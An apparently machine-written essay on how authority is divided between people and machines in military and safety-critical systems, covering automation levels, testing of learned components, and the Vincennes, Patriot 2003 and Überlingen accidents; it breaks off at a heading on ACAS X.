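# Decision making in complex military and safety-critical systems that use machine learning

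## Who decides in a complex system, and what machine learning changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or do great damage, such as an air defence network, an airliner, a car, a radiotherapy machine or a nuclear force. Decisions in these systems rarely depend on one person, because other people, rules and machines also help determine them. The crew of an air defence battery, for example, works under rules that a commander wrote weeks earlier and watches a picture of the sky assembled by computers. The crew may then have a few seconds to stop another computer from launching a missile.

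Machine learning changes how much influence different people have over a system's decisions. A machine-learning component, or learned component, is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data or simulated experience instead of writing it out as rules. Such components now sort radar contacts, analyse X-rays and steer cars. They give some influence to people who never see the battlefield or the patient, such as those who label the training data, and they make it much harder to predict how the whole system will behave.

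The armed forces have precise terms for dividing decisions. They call the whole arrangement command and control, and authority is central to it. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the U.S. Army's announcement of a revised manual, defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated ..." over the forces given to that commander for a mission.

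### Authority, ability and responsibility

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a decision or to overrule someone else's. Ability is having the skill, time, information and tools to make the decision well. Responsibility is being answerable for the result.

In an airliner cockpit, the person with the authority to decide can easily be different from the person with the most skill or the person who makes a mistake. One pilot flies while the other assists, and the captain's rank gives him or her the right to take the controls at any moment with a set phrase. The co-pilot may well be the better pilot in a crosswind that day, but if the co-pilot makes a mistake, investigators will still want to know why the captain let it happen.

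A sensible design keeps responsibility, authority and ability in proportion, so that nobody answers for more than they have the authority to decide or has authority over more than they can handle. Automation can upset this balance without anyone intending it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) gives the example of an autonomous car that suddenly hands full control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver is formally in charge but has had no time to take in the traffic, and will take the blame for a fault in the design. Writers on automation call this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

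Designers also have to decide who may transfer control between the person and the machine. In some cars, only the driver may switch the automation on or off, and the machine can at most propose a change. In others, the machine may take over the brakes when a crash is a second away, because no driver could react in time.

### How commanders delegate

In a military chain of command, each commander delegates part of their authority to subordinates, tells them how far it extends, and stays responsible for what they do with it. Rules of engagement are orders that accompany this authority and set out when a unit may use force, and how much.

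Air defence divides authority unusually finely because aircraft and missiles arrive too fast for a general to decide on each one. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, an area air defence commander sets the conditions and limits under which lower control centres may use the commander's authority, depending on the threat and the complexity of the engagements. The commander can delegate the use of several tools down to the tactical level. Air defence warning conditions grade how likely an attack is. Weapons control status sets when a crew may fire. Under "weapons free" the crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Changing one word on the radio, from "tight" to "free", therefore allows crews to fire at unidentified aircraft. Fire control orders govern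 a particular engagement, such as an order to cease fire.

Commanders also delegate by place. *Joint Publication 3-01*, the American manual for countering air and missile threats, defines weapon engagement zones and missile engagement zones. These are blocks of airspace in which one kind of weapon normally does the shooting, so that a missile crew and a fighter pilot do not both fire at the same target.

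People usually delegate decisions to a machine by switching on a pre-set mode. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, has an automatic setting in which its computer finds, tracks and fires at targets that meet fixed criteria. A captain who orders that setting has in effect approved in advance every shot at a target that meets the criteria.

In command by veto, which navies also call command by negation, a subordinate reports what he or she is about to do, then does it unless the superior objects. This is fast, but the subordinate can't tell from silence whether the superior agreed or wasn't listening.

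Several of these arrangements move a decision to an earlier moment. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control, which people exercise while the problem is in front of them. Prior control leaves time to think, but the further ahead people decide, the less they know about the situation. With real-time control, they have the facts but may not have time to consider them. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late corrections. This seems broadly right, but it relies heavily on whoever writes the criteria.

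### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

Describing the machine's share takes a finer tool than "automatic" or "manual". A widely used one comes from three American engineering psychologists, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a task into four stages:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
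3. selecting an action
4. carrying the action out

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The levels of automation come from a ten-step scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
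| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts with no regard to the person |

Level 6 is command by veto, with a machine as the subordinate. The scale is best suited to the choice of an action. In the first two stages, a high level means that the software does a lot of filtering, combining and interpreting before anyone sees the information.

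For example, a warship may detect an unknown aircraft sixty kilometres away. In the first stage, the radar receives thousands of echoes, most of them from waves, birds and weather. Software discards those, joins the remaining echoes into tracks, and merges these with tracks from other ships. In the second stage, the software works out the aircraft's speed and height, checks whether it answers an electronic identification signal, compares its flight path with known air routes, and labels the track, for instance as "unknown" or "assumed hostile". It also ranks all the tracks by threat. In the third stage, it suggests a response, such as a radio warning or a missile. The fourth stage is the launch, which requires the captain to press a button.

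The launch on this ship is at level 5, so the captain must approve it. But the captain never sees the echoes, only one clean symbol with a colour, a height and a place in a ranking. The symbol looks the same if the software has merged two aircraft into one track, or mislabelled an aircraft because it resembles something in the training data. The captain can refuse to fire at what is on the screen, but cannot ask for a second look at a contact that the software discarded as weather. The person who approves the last stage may therefore depend almost entirely on machine decisions in the first two, which may run at level 8 or above.

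People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to report. On the ship, the first kind of error is firing because the label reads "hostile", and the second is overlooking a real attacker because no alarm sounded. Experimenters have measured the effect in radiologists, among others. It matters for design because the usual remedy for an unreliable machine is to have a person check its output, which helps only to the extent that the person judges independently.

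Researchers dispute whether a model of stages and levels can predict how operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex systems, agreed with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe what operators actually do in those systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. They wanted research to move out of constrained, artificial settings. The model is easier to defend as a way to record who does what.

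### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses three terms instead of the full scale. With a human in the loop (roughly level 5), a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop (roughly levels 6 and 7), the machine acts by itself and a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop (roughly level 8 and above), no one is involved once the system is running.

Labels such as "human in the loop" describe whether anyone can still prevent a particular shot, but they cover only the end of the process. The warship would still have a human in the loop if its designers replaced all the software in the first two stages with something worse. A system that only classifies contacts as friendly or hostile fires nothing, but, as van Diggelen and colleagues point out, it may well lead people later in the process to use force.

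The labels also leave out earlier human decisions. Drawing on earlier work, the same researchers describe 24 stages between a political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack, including strategy and target selection. Only the last few stages are visible from outside. The chain has no single decision-maker, which makes it hard to hold one person responsible afterwards.

Van Diggelen and colleagues use three weapons to show how blurred the boundary is between carrying out a decision and making one. A guided torpedo hits the ship that an officer chose before launch, so few people would claim that the torpedo made the decision. A naval mine may explode when it detects the sound pattern of a certain type of ship. People chose this description, and the mine's software applies it to whatever passes. An unmanned vessel may be instructed to neutralise any contact that it classifies as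 a threat, so much depends on what its software counts as a threat. In all three cases people are out of the loop in the last minute, but they have left different amounts of interpretation to the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues think that only expert judgement can settle where the boundary lies.

People still make some of the decisions when they are "out of the loop". *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), written for testers, points out that even a fully autonomous system has a person somewhere in its chain of decisions, if only to issue the first orders. The 2017 text of the US directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, a standard that can cover choices made long before a launch.

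### How a learned component gets its behaviour

Suppose engineers want to automate the second stage on the warship, labelling aircraft. The older method is to write rules, such as one that marks an aircraft as a possible threat if it is fast, descending and not answering the identification signal. Anyone can read such a rule, argue about it and check whether the software follows it.

With machine learning, engineers instead collect many recorded tracks, and people attach the correct label to each. A model, typically a neural network, is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are arbitrary at first, and so are the labels the model produces. A training program feeds in examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for weights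 *w* that make the average of *L*(*f*(*x*, *w*), *y*) over the training examples small, where *x* is a track, *y* its correct label, *f*(*x*, *w*) the model's output and *L* a measure of how wrong that output is. The captain cares about the same average over the aircraft the ship will meet next year, which nobody can compute.

The finished machine-learning component contains no rule that a person could read. Someone who traces the program line by line will find only a large number of weighted sums. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Tate and Sparrow, two analysts who advised the Pentagon, called the component's outputs "hunches" and described the purpose of training as making the hunches accurate.

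A learned component's requirements are partly implicit in its data. Engineers supply labelled examples instead of defining "hostile", so the word means whatever the labellers had in mind, including their mistakes and disagreements. If the training data has no tracks of damaged airliners, nobody has specified what the component should do with a damaged airliner, but it will still label one.

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) says training data should be sound, meaning that every example is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning that the examples cover the inputs that can occur. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are hard to record and events that have not yet happened can only come from simulation. Engineers fill gaps with synthetic data, but they first have to find the gaps, which the National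 Academies report says could be very difficult.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component receives in use and the data engineers trained or tested it on. Sometimes only the mixture changes. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of airliners and 80 per cent of military jets. In a test where 95 per cent of the aircraft are airliners, it scores about 98 per cent. In a crisis, half the traffic might be military, and the same software, with no fault, would score just under 90 per cent. In other cases the inputs themselves are new, for example because an enemy has started to use a different decoy. Then even the separate accuracy figures for airliners and military jets are no longer a reliable guide to performance.

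One defence is to specify the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as places, weather, speeds and kinds of traffic. A driverless taxi might be limited to mapped city streets, in daylight, without snow. The domain limits the machine's authority, and its makers ought to include only conditions for which they have evidence of its ability. A taxi company can keep its cars within their domain by stopping them when it snows, but a navy has much less choice about where it will fight.

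The other common remedy is retraining on newly observed data. The National Academies committee stressed that retraining produces a new version of the model, which somebody has to evaluate again before it goes back into service, and that this continues for as long as the model is in use. The committee found systems that keep learning while they operate particularly hard to test, because they keep changing.

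### Testing, and the decision to field

Test and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the results against stated criteria. The basic steps are the same for every machine. Porter and colleagues list them: identify the system's tasks, find measurable outcomes for them, work out which conditions are likely to affect those outcomes, and choose test points that permit inferences about all those conditions. But testers first need to know that a system calls for special care. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked weapons programmes to report whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre itself counted several hundred that involved AI.

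Armed forces test a system in two phases, with different people in charge of each. The contractor and the programme office buying the system are in charge of developmental testing, which is meant to help them build it. Tate and Sparrow divide its aims into characterisation (what is the system doing?), diagnosis (why is it doing that?) and certification (has it reached an agreed goal?), and they warn that one trial seldom serves all three. Later, in operational testing, testers independent of the programme office have ordinary soldiers or sailors use the system on realistic missions to find out whether it is effective and suitable.

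Someone outside both groups decides whether to field the system, meaning to put it into service. In the American process of 2018, a senior acquisition official made this decision once the test results were available. In civilian settings, a regulator usually has to approve an aircraft type or medical device before an airline or hospital can choose to use it.

Machine learning makes a system's performance harder to predict and its failures harder to diagnose. A bridge engineer knows before construction roughly what load the bridge will carry, so testing only has to confirm that the builders followed the design. Tate and Sparrow saw no comparable science for autonomous systems that would let someone calculate performance from an algorithm and its training data. Developers have to build the system, try it and change it. When a warning system misses a threat, an outside observer can't tell whether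 the sensor failed to pick it up or the software misidentified it, judged it unimportant or held back the report.

Testing is also difficult because of the number of cases. A system's state space is the set of all combinations of inputs, internal memory and circumstances it can be in. Ten conditions with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, which would take more than three hundred years to test at one per second. For a car tyre, a few well-chosen tests are enough, because testers know from physics which conditions matter and that grip changes smoothly between them. Design of experiments, the branch of statistics used to choose those tests, requires a manageable number of important conditions and testers who know where performance might change abruptly. Tate and Sparrow expected that these requirements would generally not all hold for autonomous systems.

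Showing that something will not happen is hardest of all. Armies rely on selection, training and discipline to keep infantrymen from shooting civilians, and none tries to prove that an infantryman never will. A machine has no such background, so its makers may have to supply convincing evidence by other means that it will never shoot a civilian. Testing alone produces that evidence slowly. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, and only under the conditions of the trials.

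Tate and Sparrow's answer was to call a system dependable to the extent that people have tried as hard as they can to show that it is not, and have failed. This reverses the usual aim of testing, since programmes normally do the least testing that will support a pass. Tate and Sparrow also wanted testers to keep the whole history of failures and repairs as evidence, instead of relying on one final examination.

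Porter and colleagues focus more on authority. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate, they propose an approach modeled on the training of hospital doctors. The armed forces would first field the least risky function, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. As that record improves, the armed forces would give the system more to do and supervise it less. But a record from exercises and quiet patrols may be a poor guide to how the system would perform in a war, which is another case of distribution shift.

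Whoever approves fielding the system needs all this in a form that can be examined and disputed, such as an assurance case. This consists of a claim that the system is acceptable for a particular use, the evidence for that claim, and an argument connecting the two. For the warship's classifier, the claim would specify the waters and kinds of traffic, the evidence would include every test and every known failure, and the argument would have to explain why results from a test range should hold at sea.

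## Two air-defence errors: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

In 1988 and 2003, American air defence crews shot down three aircraft that posed no threat to them. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Neither weapon system used machine learning.

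### The airliner and the "F-14"

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar, computers and missiles. On the morning of the shootdown, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain, Will Rogers, was focused mostly on them. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the room where Rogers and his officers were running the battle.

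The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what followed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's movements second by second. They had no wreckage or flight recorder, which Iran would have had to supply, and the tapes could not show what the captain and his closest advisers had done at their consoles.

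The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Aegis detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. The airliner's transponder answered the ship's challenges with a code in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. About three minutes later, a separate indicator showed the ship's identification supervisor a code in Mode II, which is only for military aircraft. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator put the label "F-14" on the large screen.

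The code probably came from a different aircraft. The indicator picked up replies only from a window around a chosen distance, and an operator had to move the window by hand as the target moved. The supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the indicator could have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Aegis itself never linked a Mode II code to the airliner.

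The crew's picture of the aircraft then moved further and further from the recorded data.

| Distance from the ship | What Aegis recorded | What some of the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 34 miles | 6,160 feet and climbing, Mode III only | Mode II code, "F-14" |
| 20 miles | About 10,000 feet and climbing | Starting to descend |
| 15 miles | About 11,000 feet and climbing | 7,700 feet |
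| 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |
| 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Most of the reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture. Once the aircraft was within 15 miles, he called out updates whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. Two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator was calling out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners could have taken it for the altitude.

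### Who held the authority to fire

Captain Rogers had the authority to fire. Under the rules of engagement, his main responsibility was to defend his ship. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, American commanders had made clear to captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he would fire at 20 miles unless the approaching aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn it first. Less was aboard a ship in Bahrain without a usable live data link, so he could not independently check that the aircraft was an F-14.

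Inside the ship, Rogers used command by negation for air defence. His main air-warfare adviser managed the defence and made recommendations. The adviser was experienced, but he also had to report by radio on the air and surface battles. He passed on the coordinator's reports without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said that the data had meant nothing to him "because I reacted to people". Another officer should have provided a second check, but he was inexperienced, and a reorganisation by Rogers had left him working largely as a console operator. The coordinator thought this officer weak and took the lead himself. As a result, much of what Rogers believed about the target came from petty officers, who did not share his authority to fire.

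Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no fighter radar from it. When one officer jumped up and suggested it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending.

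Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles, and that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have kept its earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile".

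If Crowe was right, much of the fault lay in that default label. The crew treated the aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise, and the airliner had few ways to prove it wasn't. Its pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Even if he was listening, he might not have known the ship's warnings were meant for him, because they were addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Altitude was one of the few clues that didn't depend on a reply. Fogarty considered it among the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The correct altitude would at least have given Rogers a reason to doubt what he was hearing.

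The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. According to the Department of Defense timeline, two of the frigate's operators thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. His decision was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship.

The Navy was also operating in conditions it had not prepared for. It had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for use on the open ocean, but more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Crews with that experience may well have come to expect any aircraft they had to challenge to be military. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners.

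### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a land-based system with a radar, a control station for the crew and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-step scale of automation. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to start, its computers ran it almost entirely. That was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there would be little friendly traffic to hit. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and drones.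 Hawley and his colleagues found its software too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army put Patriot into service in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

Ballistic missiles changed the Army's practice, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Even Hawley, among the strongest critics of how the Army used this mode, accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to control each step. When several missiles arrive together in a heavy attack, an operator who has to approve every shot may let one through. Commanders in 2003 also worried that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, which they wanted to destroy at high altitude.

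The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. But the Army most needed a largely automatic system for heavy attacks, and these nine missiles came over thirty days. They were also relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

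Commanders had tried to limit Patriot's authority by type of target. In 2003 it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could engage ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. This limit depended on the software classifying each target correctly. When the software labelled a friendly jet as a missile, the battery was free to fire at it.

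### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry into a Tornado that was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. As the pilot began his descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

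Patriot's software classified a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered the challenge. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad. A Tornado descending to land without a working transponder met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

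The Patriot crew had few means of checking the label. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the aircrew did not know to follow the procedure for a failed transponder. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Patriot crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace, which might have helped them recognise a returning British aircraft.

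Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would likely have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's separate investigation, reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. That finding is compatible with the British one, because the rules and criteria the crew followed were too loose to protect a friendly aircraft.

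### The F/A-18

Army commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, this safeguard failed. A false ballistic missile track appeared on Patriot's displays. Investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18 near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots as one of his main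 worries in his last e-mail home.

The "ready" order to the Patriot battery was ambiguous because whether it authorised firing depended on a setting that the person giving the order couldn't see or had forgotten. The order meant preparation if the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and permission to fire if it was in automatic mode.

Investigators put more of the blame on the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported Central Command's finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unjust and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Both views may be partly right, but a reprimand would not have fixed the safeguard, which one misunderstood word could remove.

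### Trained to trust, and tested too little

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whom the Army then asked to examine the shootdowns, thought the problem had started long before they happened. After 1991 the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it came to trust automatic mode without good reason, despite anecdotal reports that crews had nearly hit friendly aircraft. It treated the mode as something crews could simply turn on, and did not prepare them for the different job of supervising a machine that does nearly everything itself.

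Such a supervisor has to know when the software is likely to be wrong, notice an error within seconds, and have some way to intervene. Patriot's crews lacked most of this. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, and the British board found that it had neglected false alarms. Automatic mode also had few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where an operator can influence the system during an engagement. Operators could do little except let the system run or stop it.

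Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether it should have listened. But the Defense Science Board came to similar conclusions. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic and poorly suited to the war in Iraq, and it called for more operator oversight and control.

Testing and training had exposed some of the weaknesses before the war. The encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It is much less clear that anyone had tested Patriot in airspace as crowded as Iraq's. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the thirty days of the war, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. With around 60 Patriot units watching them, there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft.

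Very rare errors matter under those conditions. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500, which might look excellent in a test report. But the system engaged only eleven targets, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so about 18 per cent of its targets were friendly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was no higher than one in 20,500, testers would have needed about 60,000 independent friendly flights without a mistake. No exercise is likely to include that many, so testers use simulators to load the real equipment with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft. Simulators can only help with faults that somebody has thought to include, and interference that produces a false missile track is easy to leave out.

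### Why the two cases need different remedies

The crew of the Vincennes misread or ignored the main sensor data, which was correct. Flight 655 might have survived if Rogers had relied on Aegis alone. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they accepted their system's incorrect classification of the aircraft.

Having a human in the loop was not enough to prevent either error. People handled every step of the decision on the Vincennes, from the first announcement of an F-14 to the turn of the key, and each added confidence to the same mistake. The Patriot crew could have withheld fire from the Tornado, but they had no independent evidence for doing so. Automation bias describes the Patriot cases well. On the Vincennes, the adviser trusted his colleagues in the same unchecked way.

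Equipment also contributed to the 1988 error. A design fault left the identification window at the airfield when the aircraft moved away, and the large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain had to hear it from his crew or look away to a small display. Fogarty recommended changes to both, which was sensible because the person making the decision needed correct information. A better screen would not have helped the Patriot crew, who needed tighter criteria, working transponders and a link to someone who knew where the Tornado was.

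Investigators were able to find the faults in both cases. The British board could say that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and could say what they should have been based on, because programmers had written them down. If engineers had instead trained the classifier on recorded tracks, the board could still have discovered that it mistook a descending Tornado for a missile, but there would have been no written criteria to tighten.

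## Aircraft collision avoidance, where the machine's order outranks the controller's

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The planes' collision avoidance systems had instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the instruction, but the Tupolev's crew also descended because an air traffic controller had told them to.

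### Fifty seconds over Lake Constance

Air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In case they fail, large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which does not use machine learning. TCAS detects the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates whether any of those aircraft will come too close. It first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that warns the crew to watch for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that they do not send both crews the same way.

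Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from flight recorders, TCAS data and radio recordings. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and a centre in Zurich was controlling them.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
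| 21:34:56 | Pilot begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; pilot complies about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew tells Zurich about the TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

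The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. "It says: climb", the co-pilot said, three seconds after the advisory. The instructor, whom the BFU considered the pilot in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot was right, but he had no official function on that flight and was sitting in a spare seat. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back on the column, then pushed it forward again after the controller repeated his order.

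The controller did not know about either advisory when he repeated the order. The Boeing's crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest. The company's managers had tolerated this night-time habit for years.

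According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also blamed international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do with an advisory. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American regulations clearly required pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, while international regulations did not address the question. He also points to a near miss over Japan 17 months earlier, when a trainee controller's instruction contradicted one aircraft's advisory. The two aircraft had 677 people on board, and the pilots avoided a collision only because they saw each other.

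### Why the order of authority has to be fixed

The controller's instruction came late, but it might still have worked. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed that far above the Tupolev. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

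In encounters like this one, where a controller has told one crew to move in the same direction as the other crew's advisory, partial compliance with TCAS can be more dangerous than none. Suppose each crew independently follows TCAS with probability *p*. The danger arises when the crew with no conflicting order follows TCAS and the other crew does not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). This probability is zero if no crews follow TCAS or if all of them do, but it is 25 per cent if half do and still 9 per cent if nine in ten do.

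It matters more that both crews know whether to obey TCAS or the controller than which of the two is more often right, because the crews have no time to ask each other. A fixed rule in favour of the controller would also have prevented one crew from obeying TCAS while the other obeyed the controller, but there are good reasons to prefer TCAS in the last half-minute. It updates its estimates about once a second, while a radar picture can be several seconds old, and it coordinates with the unit on the other aircraft. It also still works when the controller has overlooked the conflict, which is the situation it was designed for.

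The BFU wrote, in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, that the design of TCAS requires crews to follow a resolution advisory even if they have to depart from a controller's instruction or the normal right of way. Under international rules, pilots must now do the same unless the manoeuvre would itself endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over. TCAS therefore overrides the controller for less than a minute of the flight.

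On the ten-step scale of automation, TCAS is only at about level 4, since it suggests one action and leaves the pilot to carry it out. The scale understates its influence, because the pilot has to comply. After the Patriot shootdowns, critics of that system wanted operators to question it more, which is the opposite of the rule for TCAS. I don't think these positions conflict, because a false advisory usually leads to a needless climb, while a false missile track can get a friendly pilot killed.

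### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

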